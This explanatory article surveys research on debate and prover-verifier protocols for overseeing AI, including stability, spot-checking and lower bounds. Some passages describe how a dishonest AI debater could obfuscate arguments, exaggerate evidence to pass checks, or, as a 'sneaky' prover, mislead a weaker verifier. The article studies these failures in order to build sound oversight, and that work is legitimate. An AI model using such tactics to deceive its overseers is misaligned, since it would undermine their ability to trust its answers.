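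To find ρ, we can look for the least detectable way to reverse the conclusion. If a claim needs all of its q subclaims to be true, Bob can pick one at random and call it false. He is then wrong by only 1/q on each subclaim, but the conclusion is wrong every time, so ρ is q. Suppose instead that a claim needs only a majority, and two-thirds of its subclaims are true. Bob then has to call a quarter of the true ones false to bring the true share down to half. However he spreads these errors, he is wrong by at least about a quarter on some subclaim, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of subclaims.

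| Argument | Smallest error per subclaim that always reverses the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 subclaims must be true | 1/99 | 99 |
| Majority of 99, with 50 true | 1/50 | 50 |
| Majority of 99, with 66 true | about 1/4 | about 4 |
| Majority of five, with four true | 1/2 | 2 |

A vote is therefore robust only if the margin is wide. With 50 votes out of 99, reversing any one of the 50 changes the result, and the argument is nearly as fragile as a long proof. Li and colleagues point out that ρ is the same as fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists already used to measure how much of an untrusted proof a checker has to read.

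Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it is natural to require stability when people make fuzzy judgements. They compare it to the sensitivity analysis in a scientific meta-analysis, where researchers drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. This seems right for questions that rest on a body of evidence, but it is less convincing for software or a chain of reasoning, where a single wrong step can invalidate the whole result.

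### The error in the first version

The original definition of stability used Bob's conditional probabilities, meaning his probability for each subclaim given how the earlier ones came out. The corrected definition uses his marginal probabilities, meaning his overall probability for each subclaim. Chen, Li and Xun, who are now co-authors of the paper, found and fixed the mistake.

In the vote with 66 true subclaims out of 99, Bob's errors do more damage when he coordinates them. If he is wrong by 2.6 percentage points on each true subclaim independently, he will almost never make the 17 errors needed to flip the majority. But he can also judge all 66 correctly nine times out of ten and call 17 of them false together the tenth time. His error still averages only 2.6 points per true subclaim, yet the verdict is now wrong 10% of the time.

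The original definition considered only estimates whose conditional probabilities were all close to the truth. This excluded the second Bob, because once a few subclaims have come out false, his conditional probabilities for the others are wrong by far more than 2.6 points. The definition therefore implied that a lie could never shrink as it moves down the tree, but it can shrink by a factor of ρ at every level.

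The corrected condition is more accurate and more flexible. In a comment on the 2025 version, Barnes said that it excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps to be correct. The new definition allows such an argument, with ρ equal to the number of steps, but the stakes have to grow by a factor of ρ every round. That factor can be much smaller than the reward ratio Brown-Cohen and Irving required in 2025, which was at least 1/ε, or 100 if ε is 0.01.

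Brown-Cohen and Irving reported in 2025 that an argument has a stable version whenever enough independent evidence supports each of the small human judgements it ultimately rests on, though this reassuring result now looks weaker. The construction replaces each judgement with a majority vote over the pieces of evidence, a technique John von Neumann devised for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts.

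Independent evidence protects well against errors that occur separately, but does little against errors that Bob coordinates. Suppose an argument needs all q of its judgements to be right, and each is now decided by a majority vote over many pieces of evidence, all of which support it. Bob picks one of the q votes at random and declares just over half of its pieces false. The conclusion always fails, although he is wrong by only about 1/(2q) on each piece. This gives a ρ of about 2q, compared with q for the plain list of judgements. Independent evidence helps if the main claim itself can rest on a vote, but adding it beneath a list of judgements that must all be right does not make the list any sturdier under the corrected definition.

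### What the theorems say

Call the opening stake w. The main theorem has two halves, completeness and soundness.

Completeness means that an honest Alice can always earn roughly w or more, whatever Bob does and however powerful he is. It requires that, on nearly all questions, there is a ρ-stable way to split up the question and a single available model can answer every subclaim. Irving explained in the comments that if the models couldn't answer the subclaims, one could re-encode almost any problem algebraically and produce as much "independent evidence" as one liked, none of which the models could evaluate.

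Soundness says that for every possible Alice, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

w × (share of questions she answers correctly) + η

where η is a small number that the designer chooses. This Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but only by a bounded factor, which depends on η and on how the argument branches. Soundness does not require stability, or that anyone can answer the subclaims.

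The equilibrium theorem follows from comparing the two halves. Suppose Alice answers 10% of questions wrongly. A good enough Bob holds her payoff to 0.9w + η, but honesty would give her about w, so she could gain nearly 0.1w by switching. She cannot gain that much near an equilibrium, so she cannot be wrong that often. The full proof shows that her accuracy is at least 1 − 5ε at every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which she commits first.

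### A Bob who exists but whom nobody can build

In the primality example, it was obvious what Bob should say. In general, Alice may know things about her subclaims that give her a slight advantage. For instance, she may know that claims about a certain software library are usually false, and Bob's probabilities may not reflect this. The proof has to show that some Bob of reasonable size leaves her no such advantage.

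We first fix Alice's strategy and define what it means to have an edge. A test is a small program that receives a question, Bob's probabilities, and a set of true-or-false answers to the subclaims. It may call Alice a few times and outputs a number between −1 and 1. We run each test on the real answers and on answers drawn from Bob's probabilities, and average the output over the distribution of questions. If every test gives nearly the same average in both cases, Alice can't distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth.

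Alice's reward is one of these tests, since it depends only on what she says, Bob's probabilities and the answers. If Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth, she can do hardly better than if they were the truth, in which case the consistency checks would give her nothing on average. That leaves the opening reward. Bob's first probability is also indistinguishable from the truth, so the draw agrees with her answer about as often as she is right, which gives the formula for soundness.

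Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct such a Bob using online gradient descent, a standard method for improving a guess step by step when a new objection may arise at each step.

1. Start with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely.
2. Look for a test that can tell his draws from the real answers by at least some margin δ.
3. If there is one, shift his probabilities slightly in the direction that the test indicates, and adjust them so that they are valid probabilities again.
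4. Repeat until no such test is left.

If Alice's edge is knowing that claims about the software library are usually false, some test will detect it, and the next version of Bob will contain a correction that lowers his probability for those claims. Bob calls Alice to work out when to apply the correction. Each correction removes an edge that Alice could have exploited.

A bound on regret guarantees that this procedure stops. Each step's loss is the gap that its test found between Bob's draws and the real answers. Each loss is at least δ, because otherwise the procedure would have stopped. A Bob who stated the real answers would have had a loss of zero on every test. With online gradient descent, Bob's average loss after T steps exceeds that of any fixed alternative, including this perfect Bob, by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T. The average must also be at least δ, so the procedure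 has to stop within a number of steps proportional to 1/δ².

The finished Bob consists of all these corrections, each with its calls to Alice. The number of corrections is limited, so his size is too.

Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because at every step it compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers to the subclaims, and finding those answers takes exponential computing power. Trainers who already had them would not need a debate. The proof uses the procedure only to count steps, and it establishes that a Bob of limited size exists. It does not show how to find him using the rewards from real debates.

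Jacob Pfau, discussing the protocol with Barnes in the comments, asked whether the worry was that the existence of a small Bob is too weak a result to be relevant in practice. That worry is fair, but the result is still progress. In the 2018 game, no feasible Bob could win the primality debate, so training could not have found one.

The proof also lets Bob call Alice as often as he needs, so he can work out anything she can. Training has to preserve this somehow. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not, Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or her context. If Alice is a much stronger model, Irving expects her to find arguments she can navigate in ways Bob cannot defend against.

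### The bounds in a small case

The drug example, where ρ is 2, is small enough to put numbers into the theorems. It has three levels, and each split has five subclaims, so the full tree has 125 details at the bottom. Let ε be 0.01, and suppose the other conditions hold.

Under the theorem, Alice is then right on more than 95% of questions, provided that play is within 0.01/16 of an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can raise its average payoff by more than 0.000625 on a scale from −1 to 1. The tolerance is this tight because only a small part of the payoff depends on Alice's answer. The opening stake is an eighth of the final one, and each extra level halves the tolerance. It is hard to see how anyone could measure whether two large neural networks are this close to equilibrium, let alone train them to be.

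The bound on Bob's size is worse. With these numbers, it is about 4 × 10¹² times the length of the input, ignoring constant factors that the theorem does not specify. Much of this comes from the accuracy Bob needs, which is 0.000625. The bound grows with the inverse square of that accuracy, or 2.56 million.

So the proof allows Bob trillions of operations, each of which may call Alice, for a question that a person could settle by checking 125 details. The first number counts calls to an AI and the second counts human judgements. An AI call costs much less than a human judgement, but not by enough to make up for the difference in number, so this theorem alone isn't a good reason to use debate for a problem of this size.

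The theorem becomes interesting only as problems grow. With ten levels, the tree has almost 10 million details at the bottom, far too many for people to check, but a single debate still ends with one small question for the judge. This saves human labour, but the saving in AI calls takes much longer to appear. Each new level makes the tree five times larger. It also halves the error that Bob can get away with, which multiplies the bound on his size by a little over four. The tree therefore eventually outgrows the bound, but from this starting point that takes more than a hundred levels.

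Larger splits would widen the gap between the two growth rates, but in the proof Bob keeps a separate probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. Five subclaims have 32 combinations, while 99 have more than 10²⁹. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat the number of subclaims per split as a fixed constant, so the theorem is of little use for the large votes that are the best examples of stable arguments.

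These are upper bounds for the worst-case Alice. A real estimator may need far less, just as people can give sensible odds on many medical trials without considering every combination of results. UK AISI lists removing some of the factors in the bound, or showing that they are necessary, as an open problem.

### What an unstable argument costs

Suppose a claim is true, but the only argument for it is a list of 20 things that must all hold, each of which depends on another such list. The designer set the stakes to grow by a factor of 4, which suits arguments with a ρ of 4. Alice is honest, and Bob again claims that the probability is zero.

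Bob says that exactly one of the 20 subclaims is false and that it could be any of them, which gives each one a 95% chance of being true. His error falls from 1 to 0.05, while the stake rises only from 1 to 4. After another split, his error is 0.0025 and the stake is 16. If the judge now rules against him, an honest Alice with a delicate argument gains 0.04, which is almost as little as a liar would get, whereas a stable argument would have given her at least 1.

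Bob's probabilities here follow the same pattern as in the primality debate, where he was honest and Alice was obfuscating. Nothing in the exchange distinguishes the two cases, so the rewards can't either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to let both arguments fail. They describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety, since soundness holds without it and a dishonest Alice still cannot gain from an unstable argument.

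If there is also at least one stable argument for the same claim, training should push Alice towards it, because it gets a higher reward. If there is none, she has no reason to lie, but she has little reason to tell the truth either, since both get close to zero reward. Completeness, the half of the theorem that guaranteed a reward for honesty, no longer applies to these questions, so a system trained on them could end up giving wrong answers.

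The protocol's safety then depends on people noticing that training has failed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Alice's average payoff will fall below a known threshold, so trainers can tell whether training has succeeded. This check is valuable, and ordinary training on human approval has nothing like it. But a high payoff shows that Alice is truthful only if Bob's strategy is close to the best possible reply to hers. Otherwise, it may just mean that Bob is weak. And if only 2% of the questions have no stable argument, the average payoff barely changes, and Alice could answer all of those questions wrongly without violating the theorem.

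How much usefulness the protocol loses depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody knows. Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and called the paper's title a bit misleading. Barnes had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, where the hard part is rescuing honest arguments that look obfuscated. In Barnes's view, the protocol does not solve the examples in the original 2020 post.

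Barnes also thought it plausible that the honest experts in the physics debates had used the wrong tactics, and that they could have built sturdier arguments from independent lines of evidence. But a judge would still have to recognise independence. For example, three studies that used the same faulty instrument should count as only one piece of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether people can reliably tell when evidence is independent.

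Pfau suggested testing this with questions about research taste. For example, the debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, which the judge cannot see, and argue about whether the proof uses some other theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different but correct proof, so the honest one has to argue about what a natural textbook proof would look like. Pfau found it unclear what would count as independent evidence in such a case. Advice about which experiment to run next raises much the same problem, and it is the kind of question people would most like to use debate for.

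Barnes would prefer a protocol that takes into account what the debaters understand. In some long arguments, a debater who knows the subject would immediately see which branch contained any flaw, while in others, such as the search for a factor of x, nobody would see it. A protocol that distinguished between these cases could accept a long and delicate argument of the first kind. Prover-estimator debate cannot accept such an argument, because it measures only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims.

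## Can honesty be the best strategy on every single question?

The equilibrium theorem for prover-estimator debate limits only Alice's average error, so she could still get every question about some rare drug wrong. A single debate also doesn't show whether its answer is right, because the payoff on any one question is only loosely correlated with correctness.

Bob's winning reply also depends on the particular Alice he faces, because the proof constructs him by correcting for her advantages. If training changes her, she may gain new advantages that the corrections miss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore advise updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against a nearly optimal opponent.

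In July 2026 they wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. But Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, designed a different protocol for the same class of problems. Its guarantee holds on each question, and Bob can play the same way against every Alice.

### Checking one paper out of 99

Suppose an AI agent has finished a social science research project, and Alice claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice names 66 papers that she says meet this standard.

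If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 papers meet the standard, so Alice has lied about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't have to work out which ones. He picks one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of picking a paper she lied about. The debate then continues on that paper alone.

If Alice names only 50 papers, a single lie could change the result, and Bob's chance of picking the paper she lied about falls to 1 in 50. To prevent this, the protocol requires Bob to check how easily a few errors could overturn her conclusion before he picks a subclaim. If the argument is too fragile, she loses immediately.

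### How Bob decides where to look

In a vote, all 66 papers matter equally. For other kinds of argument, Bob uses fractional block sensitivity, which is the same number as the stability ρ in prover-estimator debate. Take Alice's answers to the subclaims and the rule that combines them into a verdict. A set B of subclaims is a "sensitive block" if reversing her answers to everything in B, and to nothing else, changes the verdict. Fractional block sensitivity is the solution of a linear program, which is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

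maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

The total is high if the verdict can be overturned in many ways that barely overlap, since a liar could be using any of them. In the vote, any 17 of the 66 papers form a sensitive block. We can give all these blocks the same weight and raise that weight until the weights of the blocks containing any given paper add up to 1. The total is then 66/17, or about 3.9.

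Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. The dual here puts weights on subclaims instead of blocks:

minimise Σ t_i over all subclaims i, where every t_i ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block B, the weights of the subclaims in B add up to at least 1.

In the vote, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get zero, so the weights again add up to 66/17. Bob divides each weight by this total to get his sampling probabilities, so he picks each of the 66 papers with probability 1/66.

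The dual is more useful when subclaims differ in importance. Suppose a claim requires a premise and at least two of three studies, and Alice says that all four are true. The sensitive blocks are the premise alone, any two studies, and any larger set that includes one of these. The dual gives the premise a weight of 1 and each study a weight of 1/2, so ρ is 2.5. Bob picks the premise 40% of the time and each study 20% of the time. He has a 40% chance of picking a lie whether Alice lied about the premise or about two studies. If he picked all four equally often, he would catch a lie about the premise only 25% of the time.

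Complexity theorists already knew about this kind of spot check. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013), by Justin Gilmer, Michael Saks and Srikanth Srinivasan, describes a verifier that reads each bit of an untrusted input with probability equal to that bit's weight, and rejects the input if any bit it reads differs from its expected value.

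Symmetry gives the solution directly when the rule is a vote, but the program for an arbitrary rule with 99 subclaims could have close to 2⁹⁹ constraints. In practice, Bob therefore needs either simple rules or splits into only a few subclaims.

### A round, and why liars get caught

Before the debate, the designer fixes the combining rule, the number of rounds d and the limit ρ. Alice states her answer, and each round has three steps:

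1. **Consistency check.** Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers each one. If the rule applied to these answers does not produce the answer she is defending, she loses.
2. **Sensitivity check.** Bob solves the dual program for her answers. If the total weight exceeds ρ, she loses.
3. **Sampling.** Bob draws one subclaim using the dual probabilities, and Alice must defend her answer to it in the next round.

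After d rounds, the judge decides the small question that remains, and Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's. Bob can run the sensitivity check without knowing the truth, because it uses only what Alice has said. When he calls an argument too fragile, nobody has to trust him. He can show block weights for the first program that add up to more than ρ, and anyone can check them.

The proof is short. Suppose Alice is defending a wrong answer and passes both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims that she answered wrongly. If we corrected all of them, the rule would produce the true verdict, which differs from hers, so B is a sensitive block. The dual therefore gives B a weight of at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ. So Bob picks a subclaim in B with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice then has to defend another wrong answer one level down. After d rounds, the probability that she is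 still defending a wrong answer, or has already lost, is at least

(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ^(−d).

In that case the judge sees that Alice's last answer is false, and Alice loses. The argument works no matter how she chooses her lies or how much computing power she has.

Suppose the claim about each paper rests on 99 smaller points, and each of those on 99 details that a person can check. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 details. If Alice has a two-thirds majority at every level and the limit is 4, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. The chance of missing it in all 293 runs is at most (63/64)²⁹³, just under 1%. Each run ends with one human judgement, so people check 293 details instead of nearly a million.

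The required limit depends heavily on the margin. In this table, Alice claims the same margin at every level, and the limit is the smallest whole number that allows her argument to pass.

| Subclaims Alice calls true, out of 99 | Fewest lies that could change the verdict | Limit ρ | Runs for a 99% chance of catching a lie at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2 | 35 |
| 66 | 17 | 4 | 293 |
| 60 | 11 | 6 | 993 |
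| 55 | 6 | 10 | 4,603 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | about 576,000 |

A designer could set the limit at 50 and accept even the narrowest majority, but this would save less than half the work of checking every detail. Even with a comfortable margin, the number of runs still grows exponentially with depth, though much more slowly than the tree. In the second row, each added level multiplies the number of runs by 4 and the size of the tree by 99.

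For small problems, the improvement on prover-estimator debate is large. In the drug example, where ρ was 2 and the tree had 125 details, 35 runs give a 99% chance of catching a lie. Alice answers 15 subclaims in each run, or 525 in all. The earlier theorem allowed for a Bob whose size was about 4 trillion times the length of the input.

### What "dominant" means here

Li and colleagues call honest play a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it succeeds against every opponent. If Alice's answer is right and she has a sturdy argument for it, she wins whatever Bob does. If her answer is wrong, Bob wins with overwhelming probability after enough runs, whatever Alice does. This use of the term is slightly looser than the textbook definition, because if Bob knew which subclaim was false, he would do better by picking it than by drawing one at random.

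Bob also only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not judge whether they are true, so a short program with a trusted source of random numbers could replace him. Trainers would then train one model instead of two, and would no longer have to worry about whether Bob was keeping up with Alice.

A single run is a weak training signal, though. At depth 3 with a limit of 4, the proof allows a liar to win up to 63 runs out of 64, so honesty might raise Alice's win rate by only 1.6 percentage points. If training gets her to within one percentage point of a perfect win rate, she could still be wrong on 64% of questions with one run per question, but on only about 1% if she has to win all 293 runs to earn the reward for a question. Prover-estimator debate has a similar problem, since its reward for honesty also shrinks in proportion to ρ^(−d).

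Even then, training averages over questions, so the per-question guarantee is most useful after training, when someone is about to rely on a particular answer. If that answer is wrong, checking it with 293 human judgements will reveal the error with 99% probability, no matter how the developers trained Alice.

That figure assumes a judge who makes no mistakes. If people misjudge 1% of the details at random, an honest Alice passes all 293 runs only about 5% of the time. The user would have to compare her failure rate with the rate that judging errors alone would produce, which takes many more runs.

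More worryingly, honesty is the best strategy only on questions that have a sturdy argument. Suppose 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, the narrowest possible majority. If Alice reports this truthfully, she fails the sensitivity check and loses. If she falsely adds another 16 papers, she reaches 66 and passes. Bob picks one of the false additions about a quarter of the time, and even then she can escape in the two rounds below, so she may lose as few as one run in 60. Training on single runs would therefore teach her to exaggerate her evidence. Requiring her to win all 293 runs would reduce her chance of success to about 1%, which is still better than an honest report's chance of zero. A small reward for declining to answer would probably fix this, but the published protocol has no such option.

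The guarantee also depends on the combining rule. If most papers are wrong about the assumption, Alice can truthfully show that a majority support it, unless the judge notices their errors. Li and colleagues assume a simple rule that all parties accept in advance and people can easily verify.

### Could another protocol need fewer checks?

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. Their proof favours the judge by assuming that Bob is honest and that he and the judge act as a single "checker", which sees Alice's entire tree and can question her without limit. The checker can ask the human-judgement oracle at most m questions, choosing each one based on the earlier answers.

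Suppose every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ. Then for any such checker, there are two possible worlds, one where Alice's claim is true and one where it is false, between which the checker's probability of accepting the claim differs by at most m/ρ^d. To be right with probability 1 − ε in both worlds, the checker needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d

queries. If ρ is exactly 4 and there are three levels, 99% accuracy takes at least 63 queries. The new protocol uses 293, so a better one could reduce the number by a factor of five at most.

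To see why, we can start in the world where the claim is true and record how often the checker asks about each detail. Because the sensitive blocks are so spread out, at least one at the top level receives no more than 1/ρ of the checker's queries. By the same argument, each subclaim in that block has a sensitive block that receives at most 1/ρ of the queries about that subclaim. Repeating this down the tree gives a set of details that could reverse the main verdict but receives at most m/ρ^d queries on average. If the judge's answers to exactly those details were the opposite, the checker would behave the same way unless it happened to ask about one of them.

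The bound counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's, so it is not a lower bound on human labour. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, treats a debater's queries as predictions of what a person would say and does not count them as human labour. If Bob can predict the judge well, he can run the spot checks himself against copies of Alice, then show the judge one detail on which he expects the judge to disagree with her. The AI systems would still need to do work on the order of ρ^d, but a person would make only one judgement.

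Limits on the judge's share alone are much harder to prove. In their paper on how much of a debate a judge must read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that proving the judge must read more than log n + 6 bits for some problem in P would improve on the best known lower bound on the size of logic circuits.

The theorem also assumes that every detail is a separate question and that the judge's answer to one need not reveal anything about the others. Real judgements follow patterns, so a few answers may predict many more. For example, someone who rejects one study because its sample was too small will probably reject others for the same reason. A protocol that exploited such patterns could use fewer queries. Alice may also know a different argument. In the primality example, the tree of intervals is too fragile to be useful, but the Miller-Rabin test settles the question in a few steps.

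Another possible way around the bound is to exploit what Alice cannot compute. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest letting Bob challenge her to solve subproblems related to her own, in which he has secretly planted a solution. In the primality debate, he could multiply two large primes and ask her which interval contains a factor of the product. If she can't say, she has no good reason to be confident about her own intervals. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that this approach works in some examples and fails in others.

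For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that the proof assistant Lean can check, and keeping debate for fuzzier subclaims. It then doesn't matter how fragile each step of a formal proof is, because a computer checks them all without human input. This seems the most practical of these options, though it doesn't help with a long chain of steps that each need human judgement.

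### Why a human judge has to be a black box

IP = PSPACE is the theorem that a single prover can convince a weak verifier of anything in PSPACE. The protocol in its proof needs far fewer checks than ρ^d because it turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas can also be evaluated at other numbers. For example, "x and y" at x = 5 and y = 7 is 35, which has no logical meaning but is useful for checking.

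The prover makes claims about the resulting polynomials, and the verifier tests them at random points. One such test can replace checking a huge number of cases separately, because two different one-variable polynomials of degree at most k can agree at no more than k points. If k is 10 and the verifier chooses at random from a million numbers, a false claim about a polynomial passes at most 10 times in a million.

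Suppose one step of the computation asks a person whether a study has a clear flaw. We can encode the question as a string of 0s and 1s, but the random test would also need the person's answer for strings where some digits are 5 or 7, and those strings don't encode any question. To extend the person's judgement to these strings, we would need something like the source code of that judgement. Li and colleagues therefore consider it implausible that anyone could adapt the method to people.

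In complexity theory, a result "relativises" if it stays true when everyone involved can query the same oracle. The debate theorem relativises because the debaters' moves fill in the "there exists" and "for all" parts of a statement, even when the final check queries the oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, since Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that the two classes differ for almost all oracles. With such an oracle, a single prover cannot even handle every problem in coNP, the class of claims that something has no solution.

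Chen and colleagues report that UK AISI's Alignment Team concludes a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is a sensible rule of thumb for human judges, though a method that got around it might be all the more powerful. The rule applies less clearly when a trained model stands in for the human. The developers have the model's weights, so the judge is an explicit computation, and the arithmetic method could in principle verify what it would answer. But the proof would then be about the model's judgement, and people would still have to find out how closely that matched their own.

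### Proofs with one model and a human oracle

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that a single prover has no short arguments for arbitrary computations that query a random oracle, a type of black box, even if the prover and verifier can interact and the prover has limited computing power. Intuitively, as with a fragile tree, if the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all.

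Chen and colleagues avoid this by considering only robust computations, whose results stay the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. In their most efficient protocol, the model carries out the computation and records every question to the oracle and every answer. It then sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which commits it to the record's contents, and proves that it has a record that matches the fingerprint and leads to the stated result. Finally, the verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, asks the model to reveal them, and checks the answers with a person. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the chance that the sample contains no wrong answers is at most 1/e², or about 14%. Repeating the protocol reduces this chance. With ε at 0.05, each run takes 40 human judgements.

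For the tree of papers, a liar must give wrong answers to at least 17³ = 4,913 of the 970,299 details, so a detail picked uniformly at random exposes the lie about 1 time in 197. Sampling only from the subclaims that Alice says are true raises this to about 1 in 58. Li and colleagues therefore describe the robustness condition as a special case of bounded sensitivity, in which every answer gets the same weight. The workloads differ even more, because the model must work through all 970,299 details to produce its record, while Alice answers only 297 subclaims in each run of the new debate protocol.

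Chen and colleagues' second result also covers fragile computations and needs only one query. The oracle must be a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can query at any point, including points that encode no ordinary question. A person can't serve as such an oracle, though a database can be converted into one. Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, which might eventually include some regular kinds of human judgement.

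Both of their protocols also require an explicit description of the computation in advance. Li and colleagues fix only the rule for combining subclaims and let Alice choose the subclaims during the debate. Their protocol is therefore better suited to research questions, where the model may have to work out what evidence would settle the question.

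## Which training games other than debate have honest equilibria?

Debate requires two strong models with opposed interests and a judge who is right about small questions. Other training games drop one or more of these requirements. In some, a single strong model has to convince a weaker one. In others, a model's reward depends on how its answers relate to other models' answers, so nobody has to know the truth. The Scientist AI proposal involves no game between models, only a training objective whose best solution is honest.

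### One prover and one verifier

In a prover-verifier game, a strong model, the prover, sends a message about a question, and a weaker model, the verifier, answers yes or no. Training rewards the verifier for correct answers and the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that answer is wrong. The aim is a reliable protocol, one that is both complete and sound. The verifier has to learn how to check the prover's message, whereas in debate the designer fixes the procedure for reaching a verdict.

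Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* that the outcome depends on the order of play. Suppose half of all claims are true and only true claims have proofs. If the verifier commits first, it does best to accept only valid proofs, and the prover then does best to send a proof whenever one exists. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier also commits before seeing the question, the equilibria are exactly the reliable protocols.

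If the prover commits first, it does best by giving the verifier no information. The prover's loss is −log of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If the prover sends proofs only for true claims, the verifier learns that a missing proof means no, and the prover's loss on false claims becomes unlimited. If the prover sends the same message every time, the verifier can only answer "50%", and the prover's loss is log 2, or about 0.69, on every claim. The prover also commits first in prover-estimator debate, but this does no harm there because the designer has already fixed the formula for the rewards.

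If the prover and verifier commit to their strategies at the same time, the reliable protocol is an equilibrium, but there is also an equilibrium where the verifier ignores the prover and the prover sends noise. If the verifier can choose a new strategy after seeing each question, it can choose one that always gives the right answer to that question, and never learn to check anything. Of the eight versions of the game that Anil and colleagues considered, only two have no bad equilibria.

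In one of their small experiments, each image contained a red or blue plus sign, and the verifier could look at only part of the image, so the prover sent it a message indicating where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and searched directly for messages that would fool it. The verifier was still right in 99% of the cases where it answered yes. For a verifier trained with a prover that always helped, the figure was 0%.

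Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, showed that the 2021 theorem depends on narrow assumptions, including a prover that never randomises. When these assumptions fail, a pair of strategies can be an equilibrium but not a valid proof system, or the reverse. They restored the equivalence by letting the verifier ask questions over several rounds and by training both players on the verifier's worst-case error instead of its average error. In their game, a pair of strategies is a valid proof system if and only if it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier leading.

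The extra rounds matter because a verifier can learn more by asking questions than by reading a single message. The worst-case error is harder to handle, since no finite sample of questions reveals it. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding an adversary that searches for the questions on which the verifier does worst, but their experiments left out some of these methods. In one experiment, GPT-4o tried to convince a smaller verifier, GPT-4o-mini, that Python programs met their specifications. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The best protocols raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over training it alone. Hammond and Adam-Day write that nobody should take the work, in its current form, as guaranteeing safety, and they warn that it trains a powerful model partly to mislead a weaker one.

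### From toy problems to language models

The best-known experiment with language models is *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024), which used grade-school maths problems with known answers. One model played two roles, depending on its prompt. The "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover earned them for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The verifier, built with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the cycle repeated for several rounds.

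The team also trained a prover for correctness alone. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and contractors who had 45 seconds per solution became worse at judging them. After the prover-verifier game, the helpful prover was more accurate than the original model, and contractors could judge its solutions about as well as the original model's. But it was less accurate than the prover trained for correctness alone (60% against 80%, in figures that Kim and Lee later gave). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

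Contractors also caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors as training went on, which suggests that people and small verifiers share some weaknesses, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with as much computing power as the prover stopped becoming more robust, perhaps because the prover could then predict its mistakes.

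*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removed the legibility tax by splitting the work between two models. A "solver" is trained only for correctness, and a "translator" rewrites its solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. At equilibrium, the translator keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. On grade-school maths, the solver got 57.0% right, the translated solutions got 56.9%, and a prover trained with the older method got 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also note that their version of the older method did not let the prover reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

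Other follow-ups apply the idea to models that have already been trained. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has one off-the-shelf model question another and uses the verdict to decide which answers to withhold. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a human verifier who makes mistakes.

This line of work has a serious gap as a guarantee for systems that outperform people, because the verifier learns from questions whose answers somebody already knows. Kirchner and colleagues hope that the verifier's skill carries over to questions without known answers, but they did not test this. Their theorem also assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, which is not true of any trained network.

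### A verifier written by hand

If someone can write the verifier as a program and prove it sound, only the model that answers needs training. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls a model "self-proving" if it usually gives a correct answer and convinces such a verifier that the answer is correct.

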